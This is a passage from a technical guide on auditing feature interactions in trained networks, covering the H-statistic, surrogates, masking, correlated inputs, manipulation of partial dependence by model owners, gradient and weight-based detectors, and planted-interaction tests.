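This growth is why the correction is recommended mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. For larger inputs, the number of calls should be much greater than $n^{k-1}$. The next table gives $n^{k-1}$ for three input sizes.

| Parts | Pairs | Triples | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 27,000 |
| 256 | 256 | 65,536 | 16.8 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |

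The rule is approximate because the theorem assumes that the maskings are independent of the surrogate, whereas ProxySHAP uses the same maskings to fit the trees and to correct them. Experiments on 32 tabular datasets support the rule. For pairs, the correction reduced the error more as the number of calls grew, but less as the number of features grew. For higher-order interactions, it sometimes increased the error at medium numbers of features, even with many calls.

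Without the correction, the auditor depends entirely on the trees, whose depth limits the order of the interactions they can contain. A path with six splits can combine at most six features, which form 15 pairs and 20 triples. The shallow trees that worked best for pairs in inputs of more than 1,000 features had a depth of at most three, so they would give exactly zero for any group of four features. An auditor looking for larger groups needs deeper trees. Friedman and Popescu caution that deeper trees can be counterproductive when main effects and small interactions dominate, because an ensemble of a given size then contains fewer of the simple rules that best describe those effects.

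### Grouping pixels and words

An auditor can also reduce the number of features by treating several inputs as one. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pixel pairs. Butler and colleagues divided each image into 48 patches, which form 1,128 pairs and 17,296 triples. Grouping words into sentences can also make masking more realistic, because removing a sentence disturbs a text less than scattering placeholders through it.

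Grouping inputs hides interactions within each group. If "never" and "fails" belong to the same sentence and the auditor always masks them together, the auditor sees only the network's score with both words, 4, and with neither, 2. The sentence seems to have a modest positive effect of 2, and the auditor can't detect the large interaction between the words. An interaction between two sentences is also ambiguous, since it might come from one word in each or from a combination of ten words.

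Grouping inputs into units can also make an interaction look like a main effect. In the $x_1x_2x_3$ example, each input is 1 when present and −1 when masked. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ belong to the same unit, they always have the same value, so their product is 1 and the output equals $x_3$. The audit would show that $x_3$ acts alone and that the unit containing $x_1$ and $x_2$ has no effect.

Kang and colleagues describe earlier methods that score single features, starting with paragraphs and then moving to sentences or words. The same approach works for interactions. A text of 256 words in 16 sentences of equal length has 2,763,520 triples of words but only 560 triples of sentences. If two sentences interact strongly, the auditor can split both into words and keep the other 14 whole. That gives 46 units and 15,180 triples, few enough to examine closely.

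This search again assumes hierarchy, because it only splits sentences that had an effect as a whole. In the $x_1x_2x_3$ example, the auditor would never split the unit that contains $x_1$ and $x_2$. Repeating the search with different boundaries partly guards against this. If the new units separate $x_1$ from $x_2$, the output no longer depends on $x_3$ alone, and the apparent main effect changes. If an effect changes when only the boundaries move, the auditor has reason to split the units involved, even if they seemed unimportant at first.

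## When the inputs are correlated

Partial dependence mixes feature values from different rows. When features are correlated, some of the resulting rows describe cases that never occur, such as a 20-year-old who has held a driving licence for 30 years. The H-statistic then depends partly on how the network responds to these cases.

### Two networks that agree on every row

Suppose $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ in the data, and their shared value is −1, 0 or 1 equally often. One network computes $f = x_1^2$ and another computes $g = x_1x_2$. Both return 1 when the inputs are −1 or 1, and 0 when they are 0, so nobody could distinguish the networks by their predictions on the data.

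To get the partial dependence on $x_1$, the auditor combines each value of $x_1$ with all three values of $x_2$ and averages the outputs.

| $x_1$ | $f$ at $x_2$ = −1, 0, 1 | Average | $g$ at $x_2$ = −1, 0, 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 |

The partial dependence on $x_2$ is flat for both networks. For $f$, the partial dependence on $x_1$ reproduces the whole joint effect, so pairwise H is 0. For $g$, neither feature has a main effect, so the whole joint effect counts as interaction and H is 1.

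The difference comes entirely from combinations such as (1, −1), which the data do not contain. Here they make up six of the nine combinations. If 500 rows all had different values, 249,500 of the 250,000 combinations used to compute each partial dependence would be missing from the data.

Even so, an H of 1 correctly describes $g$. Between −1 and 1, the difference of differences of $g$ is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 4, while that of $f$ is 0. Suppose the two inputs are the same measurement copied from two databases, and the second database records the wrong sign. The output of $f$ doesn't change, but the output of $g$ flips from 1 to −1. An auditor who wants to know how the network would respond to such a change needs a measure that is faithful to the model, as H is here.

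The answer is different if the goal is to be faithful to the data. If $x_1$ has always equalled $x_2$, the interaction in $g$ has never affected a prediction, and $x_1^2$ describes the network's behaviour just as well. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case with two identical yes-or-no features, and calls the choice of which one to credit arbitrary. The ambiguity comes from gaps in the data, so it affects every method that uses such data to split a model into main effects and interactions.

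Features that aren't identical can also leave some combinations of values out of the data. If there are no big houses in good locations, the data contain only three kinds of house, with predicted prices of 150,000, 200,000 and 250,000. A base price, a size effect and a location effect can match any three prices exactly, and here they add up to 300,000 for a big house in a good location. The network has an interaction if it predicts any other price for that house, such as 400,000.

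The choice between the two views should depend on whether the missing combinations could occur once the network is in use. A developer might build the first big house in a good location, and then the 400,000 would matter. No driver can have held a licence for longer than they have been alive, so an interaction that exists only for that combination can't harm anyone.

### Extrapolation

Querying a model at feature combinations absent from the data is called extrapolation. Training barely constrains a network's outputs there, so two equally accurate networks can differ widely.

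Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, tested how much this matters. In their simulation, the effect of $x_1$ on the outcome has a slope of 3 when $x_3$ is positive and −3 otherwise. A third feature, $x_2$, has no effect. Their method, GADGET, looks for the feature whose value best explains why the effect of $x_1$ varies from row to row and splits the data on it, so the correct first split is on $x_3$.

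One experiment tested GADGET on neural networks trained on 1,000 rows, with 30 runs at each of four levels of correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$. Up to a correlation of 0.7, GADGET always split on $x_3$ first, which was correct. At 0.9, it did so in only 70% of runs with partial dependence, but in 100% with accumulated local effects, a method that changes feature values only slightly. With a simpler model that already contained the right terms, partial dependence still led to the correct split in 97% of runs. The networks did worse because they are more flexible where they have no data.

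This case resembles the two networks above. When $x_1$ and $x_3$ are nearly equal, they nearly always have the same sign, so the interaction looks almost the same as $3|x_1|$, a main effect of $x_1$. Some of the 30 networks may have learned something close to that main effect. For those networks, a different first split would misrepresent the simulated data but not the network.

The networks' accuracy did not indicate a problem. At a correlation of 0.9, their mean squared error on new data was 0.104, close to the 0.09 that noise alone would cause and lower than at any weaker correlation. New data from the same source have the same gaps as the training data, so testing on them doesn't measure what a network does in those gaps.

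### Interactions learned from collinearity

Correlation can also cause a model to include an interaction that the true relation lacks. Friedman and Popescu explain that if the outcome depends nonlinearly on one feature, a learner can approximate that dependence with an interaction between the feature and others strongly correlated with it. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, the product $x_1x_2$ accounts for 90% of the variance of $x_1^2$. A learner fitted to noisy data could easily end up with a mix of the two terms.

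Friedman and Popescu discourage spurious interactions between correlated features while the trees are growing. Before each split, they multiply the estimated improvement by a factor $\kappa$, greater than 1, for any feature that the path has already used. Suppose a path has already split on a driver's age. Splitting on age again would improve the fit by 9.5, and splitting on the years since the driver got a licence would improve it by 10. With $\kappa = 1.1$, the score for age rises to 10.45, so the tree splits on age again and this split doesn't add the second feature to the rule. The second feature can still enter the model through other paths and other trees.

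If $\kappa$ is too large, it also excludes genuine interactions. Friedman and Popescu recommend the largest value that does not worsen predictions on held-out data. They add that the penalty is less effective against some other kinds of association between features and works only for tree-based methods.

An auditor therefore can't apply the penalty to a finished network. They could apply it to a surrogate, but this is risky. Penalised trees fitted to the outputs of $g$ on real rows would probably learn $x_1^2$ and show no interaction. This would describe the data fairly but hide what the network does when its inputs differ.

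Inglis and colleagues produced a false interaction of this kind with the Friedman benchmark, whose formula includes $10x_4$ and $5x_5$ as separate terms. They replaced $x_5$ with $0.3x_5 + 0.7x_4$, which gave the two features a correlation of about 0.92, and fitted a random forest to 1,000 rows. Unscaled H, which drops the denominator, still showed a moderate interaction between $x_4$ and $x_5$. Dropping it did not help here because both features have large effects.

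They attribute the false interaction to bias in the forest's partial dependence. The data contain no rows with a high $x_4$ and a very low $x_5$, so for that combination the forest averages outcomes from rows that differ in one feature or the other. A forest also never predicts beyond the range of its training outcomes, which flattens its partial dependence at the extremes even without correlation. Inglis and colleagues suggest checking suspicious pairs on a two-feature partial dependence plot. But the plot relies on the same extrapolated predictions, so it helps only if it also shows where the data lie.

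Herbinger and colleagues found something similar with a support vector machine, another flexible model. The outcome was $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2x_1x_2$, where $x_3$ was a noisy copy of $x_2$. $x_3$ has no interactions in this formula, but its one-against-all H was high enough that an auditor could have counted it as interacting, depending on the threshold.

They then tried a permutation test, which shuffles the outcomes among the rows, retrains the model 100 times and records how much each feature's effect varies between rows. The test rejected $x_3$ every time and nearly always accepted $x_1$ and $x_2$. But shuffling the outcomes removes the main effects that a correlated feature's effect could be mistaken for. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the test can fail when a false effect is easier to learn than the true one. The parametric bootstrap is safer here because it keeps the main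 effects and the correlations among the inputs.

### Values of H above 1

H² can exceed 1, even though it is meant to be a share of variation. *Feature Interaction* explains that this happens when the interaction varies more than the joint effect that contains it.

A third network computes $x_1x_2 - \tfrac12x_1^2$ on the same data, where $x_1$ equals $x_2$. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is $-\tfrac12x_1^2$, and the partial dependence on $x_2$ is flat. The table gives the centred values.

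| $x_1 = x_2$ | Output | Joint effect | Main effect of $x_1$ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

The remainder is twice the joint effect in every row, so H² is 4 and H is 2. The main effect and the interaction have opposite signs in every row, so they partly cancel. If the network computed $x_1x_2 - x_1^2$ instead, they would cancel completely. The output would be 0 in every row, and H would be undefined.

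When features are independent, their main effects and interactions can't cancel systematically like this, so H² can exceed 1 only slightly, because of chance correlations in the sampled rows. A value well above 1 is therefore a clear sign of dependence, but a value of 1 or less doesn't rule it out, since on perfectly correlated data $g$ has an H of exactly 1 and $f$ has an H of 0.

### Masked inputs

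Masking has the same problem. For the input (1, 1) and the reference row (−1, −1), the local interaction in $g$ is 4, and half of it comes from the outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Herbinger and colleagues point out that Shapley values can involve the same extrapolation whenever the replacement values don't depend on the features that are kept.

Neighbouring words in a text depend strongly on each other. Masking "San" but not "Francisco" leaves a phrase that may have been very rare in a language model's training data. A large measured interaction between the two words could mean that the model combines them when it processes ordinary text, or only that it responds oddly to half a name. ProxySPEX removes about half of the words at random, so nearly all of its queries are similarly broken texts.

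High fidelity doesn't rule this out, because the fresh maskings that test it are as unlike real text as the ones used for fitting.

The auditor could instead replace each masked word with one that fits the remaining text. This keeps the queries realistic, but the replacement for "San" before "Francisco" would nearly always be "San" again. The word would then seem to have no effect, even if the network relies on it heavily.

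### Hiding behaviour where there are no data

A network's owner can exploit extrapolation to manipulate the partial dependence. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) altered models to keep their original predictions for inputs that resembled real data and give different ones elsewhere. By choosing those different predictions, they could give the partial dependence almost any shape.

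They first tried this on a model of car insurance claims trained on 100,000 French policies. The driver's age had a correlation of 0.92 with another feature, the age of the driving licence. They made the partial dependence on the driver's age and on the vehicle's value almost flat, while keeping the model's predictions for most real customers as before. They did the same for age and race in a neural network trained on 5,836 records from the COMPAS data, where the strongest correlation between age and any other feature was only 0.58.

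In a simulation, weak correlations were enough for an altered model to produce misleading partial dependence. Six features had pairwise correlations of 0.3. The first five each raised the outcome equally, and the sixth had no effect. The altered model's partial dependence suggested that the first feature had little effect and the sixth had a strong one, yet the model gave the same prediction as the original for 92.09% of held-out rows. Xin and colleagues note that a correlation of 0.3 is hard to see in a scatter plot.

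They manipulated the plots of single features and did not test H, but H uses the same queries, and the networks $f$ and $g$ show that it can be manipulated too. An owner whose network computes $x_1x_2$ could make it return $x_1^2$ wherever the inputs differ, which would lower H from 1 to 0 without changing any prediction on the data.

Plotting a separate curve for every row, instead of only the average curve, helped reveal the manipulation in the COMPAS model. The manipulation was much harder to see in a plot of only the 10th and 90th percentiles of the curves. Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots to establish that a model doesn't discriminate, especially when the people who supply the explanation and those who rely on it have opposing interests.

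### Moving features only slightly

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of the impossible queries. To compute the effect of a driver's age, the auditor divides the range of ages into narrow intervals. For each driver, the auditor sets the age to the lower and upper edges of its interval, keeps the other features the same, and records the difference between the two outputs. A 20-year-old might be queried as 19 and 21, but not as 60. The auditor then averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages, starting from the youngest age.

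For $g$, a small increase in $x_1$ changes the output by $x_2$ times the increase. If the data fill a whole range of values instead of just three, ALE averages this change over rows where $x_2$ equals $x_1$, so the accumulated effect of $x_1$ is $\tfrac12x_1^2$. Likewise, the effect of $x_2$ is $\tfrac12x_2^2$. On the data, the two effects add up to the whole output and leave no interaction. For $f$, the effect of $x_1$ is $x_1^2$ and that of $x_2$ is zero, so ALE still shows that $f$ does not depend on $x_2$.

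Inglis and colleagues suggest replacing the partial dependences in unscaled H with the corresponding ALE functions. Another option, conditional sampling, keeps the formula for H but averages only over rows in which the feature already has the chosen value, or over artificial rows drawn to match it. The table compares these choices for two normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each entry is the variance left after subtracting the two main effects, divided by the output's variance. The last row uses Giles Hooker's decomposition, described below.

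| Source of the main effects | $x_1x_2$, correlation 0 | $x_1x_2$, correlation 0.5 | $x_1x_2$, correlation 0.9 | $x_1^2$, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional averages | 1 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| ALE | 1 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Hooker's decomposition | 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0 |

Conditional averages give the worst result. They assign $x_1^2$ an interaction of 0.66, although it doesn't use $x_2$. Because $x_2$ predicts $x_1$ well, the average output changes with $x_2$, and the formula subtracts nearly the same effect twice. Conditional sampling also requires a model of how each feature depends on all the others, which is hard to estimate when there are many features.

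ALE avoids this error here, but its result depends on the data as well as the network. The product $x_1x_2$ is the same function in all three columns, yet its ALE interaction falls from 1 to 0.02 as the correlation rises. For any fixed $x_2$, the product is a straight line in $x_1$, but the ALE curve is a parabola. Xin and colleagues cite Ulrike Grömping's argument that partial dependence is conceptually sounder than ALE. Partial dependence recovers additive effects and also, up to a constant factor, the shape of an effect that multiplies the rest of the model.

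### A decomposition for dependent inputs

Hooker's decomposition, from 2007, extends the functional ANOVA to correlated features. It requires every piece $f_S$ to satisfy

$$E\left[f_S(X_S)\,h(X_T)\right]=0$$

for every smaller set of features $T$ inside $S$ and every function $h$ of those features. The average is over the real joint distribution, so common combinations count most and impossible ones count for nothing. Heiß and colleagues give a related condition that uses the joint density as a weight.

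For two features, the pure interaction has to be uncorrelated with any function of either feature alone. In practice, this means fitting the best sum of two main effects to the network's outputs and treating the remainder as the interaction. When the features have a correlation of 0.9, main effects of about $\tfrac12x_1^2$ and $\tfrac12x_2^2$ account for 99% of the variance of $x_1x_2$.

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit form for these pieces when the features are continuous. Each piece is a weighted sum of known functions, which are polynomials divided by the density of the features involved. An auditor can estimate the weights by regression, using only real rows and the network's outputs for them.

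With no interactions above order two, the decomposition reproduced between 88% and 99% of the variance in the outputs of networks trained on six datasets. For three of the networks, including one with 81 inputs, main effects alone reproduced 88% to 94%. Because the fit uses only real rows, these figures don't show how the networks would behave if correlated features no longer varied together.

The theory requires a minimum density at every combination of values within the features' ranges. Drivers' ages and licences fail this condition because one corner of their joint range is empty. Ferrere and colleagues also leave open how accurate the estimates are for a given number of rows.

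The paper on categorical inputs allows empty combinations, but the decomposition is then no longer unique. Ferrere and colleagues choose among the possible decompositions by considering main effects first, then pairs, and adding a term only if the earlier ones can't reproduce it on the data. In one test, the function was the sign of $x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, and $x_3$ always equalled $x_2$. The method attributed all the variance to $x_1$ and $x_2$, including 11% to their interaction, and none to $x_3$, although the function uses it.

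A method that tries main effects first can still find interactions. For a transformer that classifies poker hands, main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance in its output, as expected when a card's value depends on the others. But the calculation is slow when there are many combinations. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 black or white pixels, the main effects took 10 seconds to compute and explained 54% of the variance. A decomposition with 10,000 terms took 15 minutes and still left 14% unexplained.

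### Regions and groups

An auditor can also divide the data into regions and measure effects separately in each. When $x_1$ and $x_3$ were independent in the simulation described earlier, a single split near $x_3 = 0$ removed 98% of the variation in the effect of $x_1$, so one curve in each region described nearly every row. Splitting also keeps partial dependence from combining values from opposite ends of the data. For example, an auditor might compute H separately for drivers under 30 and over 60 to avoid pairing a young driver with a licence issued in the 1970s.

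Regions reduce extrapolation but don't eliminate it, because features can remain correlated inside each one. Each estimate also uses fewer rows, and there are several H values to report instead of one. Those values don't show interactions with the feature that defines the regions. If the search for regions itself uses partial dependence, it can go wrong at high correlations, as it did in 30% of the runs with neural networks.

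The simplest remedy is to treat strongly correlated features as a single feature. For example, the auditor can replace the driver's age and the licence's age together, always taking both from the same row, and compute H between this group and the vehicle's value. No query then contains an impossible combination of the two ages. If the group is independent of the other features, H can be interpreted as usual.

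Grouping inputs hides the interactions inside each group, as it does when words are grouped into sentences. The networks $f$ and $g$ would look identical, because both compute the square of the value the two inputs share. Grouping also requires features that form clear groups. If six features all have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the auditor would have to put them all in one group, leaving nothing to measure.

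### A check before trusting H

An auditor can check in two ways whether extrapolation is likely to affect a particular H, and both take little or no extra time running the network.

The first check compares the queries with the data. The auditor takes a sample of the mixed rows behind the partial dependences, adds an equal number of real rows, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than guessing on rows it wasn't trained on, the queries look realistic and correlation is unlikely to be a serious problem. If it is nearly always right, H is computed mostly from cases unlike the data. A table of correlations is a weaker check because it shows only two features at a time, and several weak correlations can add up, as they did in the simulation by Xin and colleagues. The check requires no network calls because the classifier uses only the inputs.

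The second check tests whether the interaction affects real cases. The auditor records the network's outputs for, say, 10,000 real rows and fits two models to them, one with only main effects and one that adds a joint term for the suspicious pair. The auditor then compares how well the models predict the network's outputs for other real rows. If the network computes $x_1x_2$ and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the joint term would raise the share of variance explained from 64% to 100%. With a correlation of 0.9, it would add only one percentage point.

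| Pairwise H | Gain from the joint term on real rows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| high, with a sizeable unscaled H | large | The interaction affects real predictions. |
| high, with a sizeable unscaled H | negligible | The interaction matters only where the features come apart. |
| low | large | Outputs for unrealistic inputs hide the interaction, perhaps deliberately. |
| low | negligible | Neither method finds a pairwise interaction. |

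Xin and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for single features. If the curves of an additive model fitted to the network differ clearly from the partial dependences, someone may have tampered with it. Ordinary extrapolation can also cause such a difference, so the auditor should look at the individual queries before concluding that anyone did.

When H is high but the joint term adds almost nothing, the auditor should ask the network's owner whether the feature combinations missing from the data could occur as inputs, for example through a data error, a new group of customers or an applicant who changes only one of the two features. If they could, the auditor should report the interaction and name the combinations that trigger it.

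## Confirming a reported interaction

H, the tree surrogates and the masking methods all rely only on the network's inputs and outputs, so they can share an error, such as one caused by the network's response to unrealistic inputs. Before reporting an interaction, an auditor can check it by looking for it in the network's weights and gradients, testing the audit on an interaction of known size, and changing the features directly in new cases.

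### Reading the weights

Neural Interaction Detection, from Tsang and colleagues, needs no queries. It examines the weights that connect the features to the first hidden layer. Two features can combine at a unit only if both have a sizeable weight there, and the combination matters only if the unit influences the output. The method has three steps:

1. Compute each unit's influence. Follow every path from the unit to the output, multiply the absolute weights along the path, and add up the products.
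2. For a group of features, take the smallest absolute weight that any of them has at the unit, and multiply it by the unit's influence.
3. Add up the results over all units in the first hidden layer.

In symbols, the strength of a group $I$ is

$$\omega(I)=\sum_i z_i\,\min_{j\in I}\left|W_{ij}\right|,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ at unit $i$ and $z_i$ is the unit's influence.

Suppose a first-layer unit in a credit network has weights of 0.9 for debt, −0.6 for income and 0.1 for age. It feeds two second-layer units with weights of 0.5 and −1, and those units feed the output with weights of 2 and 0.3. Using the absolute values of the weights, the first-layer unit's influence is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3.

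| Group | Smallest weight | Strength at this unit |
|---|---|---|
| debt and income | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 |
| debt and age | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13 |
| income and age | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13 |
| debt, income and age | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13 |

Tsang and colleagues compared six kinds of average for the second step, and the minimum ranked the most true interactions ahead of any false one. They also give a theoretical reason for using the minimum. In the quadratic that best fits a single ReLU unit with two inputs between −1 and 1, the size of the $x_1x_2$ coefficient is between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller weight, however large the other weight is.

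To find larger groups, the method sorts the features by weight at each unit and takes only the top two, the top three and so on as candidates. With 20 features, this gives 19 candidates per unit, out of about a million possible groups.

The weights can be misleading because the method ignores the constant that each unit adds to its sum. If two inputs lie between −1 and 1, the unit $\max(0, x_1+x_2-5)$ always returns 0 and $\max(0, x_1+x_2+5)$ always returns $x_1+x_2+5$. Neither unit contains an interaction, but both score as high as $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$, which does. Absolute values also hide cancellation between units. Tsang and colleagues point out that $\max(0, s)-\max(0,-s)$ equals $s$, so if $s$ is a weighted sum of features, two units that each combine features can add up to a purely additive function.

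A real interaction can also score zero. Suppose one first-layer unit computes $\max(0,x_1)$, another computes $\max(0,x_2)$, and a second-layer unit computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$ from their outputs $a$ and $b$. The features interact in the second layer, but the score is zero because no first-layer unit depends on both.

The scores also depend on the units of measurement. Recording income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds multiplies its weight by 1,000 in an otherwise identical network. An auditor should therefore multiply each first-layer weight by the standard deviation of its feature before comparing groups.

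### The test on ten functions

In 2018, Tsang and colleagues tested the method on ten known formulas with ten features each, which Diamond later reused. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting one. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| Method | Fitted model | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| H-statistic | RuleFit's rules and linear terms | 0.764 |
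| Additive Groves | sums of trees | 0.87 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | feedforward network | 0.92 |

Each method was applied to a different model, so these figures do not show that weights reveal a network's interactions better than H does. RuleFit may have ranked some true pairs low because its rules had not learned them.

On one of the ten functions, the score depended heavily on the network's design. The function contains the term $\sqrt{x_8^2+x_9^2+x_{10}^2}$, which three separate curves can approximate well. The plain network scored 0.98, while a second design, which gave each feature its own small network to capture main effects, scored 0.70. Tsang and colleagues explain that the second design had learned the term as main effects. Its weights may therefore have correctly reflected what the second network learned, even though the low score counts as a failure.

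Gao and Sun have since compared methods on the same fitted networks, using 12 functions that include these ten. Unscaled H computed on a grid ranked 95% of the true pairs in the top 15, compared with 94% for Integrated Hessians, a gradient method, and 67% for Neural Interaction Detection. They did not run scaled H² on the networks. Tsang and colleagues trained their own networks with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. A deployed network may have been trained without such a penalty, which would make its weights harder to interpret.

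The weights are better used to support a reported interaction than to rule one out. If H is high for a pair of features and the pair also ranks highly by the weights, the finding is less likely to come from the choice of reference rows, because the weights don't depend on those rows. If H and the weights give different results, the auditor should query the network at the four combinations of a low and a high value of each feature.

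The method is even weaker for interactions among three or more features. Tsang and colleagues report that it often mistakes the three pairwise interactions in $x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3$ for a single three-way interaction. The three-way H-statistic distinguishes the two cases because its numerator is zero for this function when the inputs are independent.

### Reading the gradients

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians, which measures interactions in a single prediction. It builds on Integrated Gradients, a method that credits each feature with part of the difference between the output for an input $x$ and the output for a baseline $x'$. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the output's sensitivity to the feature along the way:

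$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

This credit is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much of it depends on another feature. Applying the same method to $\phi_i$ gives the interaction

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\left(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

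For $f=x_1x_2$ with an input of (2, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and the average of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4. The interactions $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ are therefore each 2 × 3 × 1/4 = 1.5. The terms $\Gamma_{11}$ and $\Gamma_{22}$, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as main effects, are also 1.5 each. All four add up to 6, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

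The difference of differences for the same input and baseline is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6, which is four times as large as $\Gamma_{12}$. For $x_1^3x_2$, it is more than five times as large. An auditor can compare how the two measures rank pairs, but should not expect the values to match.

Integrating along a path can also detect interactions that the mixed derivative at the input alone misses. Janizek and colleagues trained a network to return a high value when exactly one of two features is on. The output was flat around all four possible inputs, so every derivative there was zero. The path from "both off" to "both on" passes through the region where the output changes, so Integrated Hessians found the negative interaction.

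Integrated Hessians reduces extrapolation when inputs are correlated. In the earlier example where $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) contains only points where the two are equal, so the method never evaluates the network at (1, −1). It still gives the pair an interaction of 1/4 for $x_1x_2$ and 0 for $x_1^2$. However, it relies on the network's slopes in directions that the training data barely constrained, so some extrapolation remains.

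Unlike outside methods, gradient methods require the auditor to differentiate the network, which is rarely possible through a commercial interface. The auditor must also choose a baseline. The function must have second derivatives along the path, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists as a condition for the method's theoretical guarantee. Tree ensembles and ReLU networks do not meet this condition.

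Janizek and colleagues replace $\max(0,z)$ in a trained ReLU network with a smooth curve called SoftPlus, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, without retraining the network. With $\beta = 10$, the curve returns 0.07 instead of 0 at $z=0$ and is almost identical to ReLU far from zero. Increasing $\beta$ brings the curve closer to ReLU but slows the calculation. For a network with one unit, their bound on the number of points needed along the path grows with $\beta^2$.

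The smoothed network is a slightly different function from the one under audit. *H-Sets* (2026), which searches for groups of interacting pixels in image classifiers, reports that SoftPlus introduced noisy interaction patterns. An auditor can guard against this by comparing the two networks' outputs on the reference rows and checking the strongest pairs with finite differences on the original network.

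Gradients save time when there are many features. Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 inputs and estimated that, with 500 features, even a rough approximation of the Shapley interactions would take 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians was much faster because a graphics processor can calculate the derivatives for all pairs in parallel. It also works on networks with convolutions or attention, which Neural Interaction Detection does not support.

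Two sound measures can rank interactions differently. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) compares H² with how much each interaction improves predictions on new data when added to a model of main effects. Largely the same pairs ranked highest on both measures, but in a different order. An auditor should expect different measures to identify mostly the same strong interactions, and should investigate any pair that tops one list but is missing from the other.

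### Planting a known interaction

Agreement between methods doesn't show how often the whole audit misses something. To find out, an auditor can plant an interaction of known size and see whether the audit finds it:

1. Keep the real inputs, so that their correlations and rare combinations stay the same.
2. Generate artificial outcomes from an additive model fitted to the real ones, add an interaction between two chosen features, and add a realistic amount of noise.
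3. Train a network on these outcomes with the original design and settings.
4. Run the same audit, with the same number of rows and the same thresholds.
5. Repeat with different sizes of interaction, including zero.

If the audit doesn't report the interaction, either the network didn't learn it or the audit failed to detect it. To tell which, the auditor can also run the audit on the formula that generated the outcomes, as Oh did. If the audit finds the interaction in the formula but not in the network, the auditor should query the network directly to see whether the network learned it.

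Another version takes less compute because it needs no training. The auditor leaves the deployed network unchanged and adds the interaction to its outputs, for example by raising a credit network's predicted risk by 4 percentage points whenever an applicant has both of two yes-or-no features. If the features are independent and each is present in half of the rows, the added 4 points leave a remainder of +1 or −1 point in each of the four combinations. The unscaled H should therefore be 1 point if the network had no interaction of its own for this pair. This version tests whether the audit can detect the interaction among the deployed network's other interactions, but not whether training would produce such an interaction.

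An auditor needs to know how strong an interaction is, as well as whether it exists. Benchmarks usually count a pair of features as interacting if they share a term in the formula. Gao and Sun calculated the interaction strengths in the ten functions, using the version of the data that Diamond uses. Of the 104 pairs counted as interacting, 40 had strengths below 2% of the function's standard deviation, and two of those had no interaction over the range of the inputs. Missing pairs this weak matters very little in an audit.

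Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, used planted interactions to test a rule common in audits of language models. The models had answered questionnaire items about invented people with different identities. Under the rule, auditors report an interaction when a combination of two identities moves the answers further from a reference than either identity does alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, and rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 on depression, a distance of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Auditors using the rule would report an interaction because 5 is more than 4, although the two effects merely add up.

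Rahul and colleagues took real answers from three models and rebuilt them so that each identity kept its own effect but no two identities interacted. In 150 such datasets, each with 738 combinations to test, the usual rule produced an average of 66.1 false interactions. Their own method, which compares each combination with the prediction of an additive regression, averaged 0.09. When they then planted interactions, their method detected 84% of them, while the usual rule detected 32% even after they had corrected its false alarms.

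Datasets with no planted interaction can reveal problems that the others don't. Questionnaire answers are whole numbers, so Rahul and colleagues also rounded the artificial answers. Their method then reported at least one interaction in 20% of these datasets, up from 8.7% without rounding. Rounding turns some additive effects into real interactions on the rounded scale, so the increase comes partly from using rounded answers as the output.

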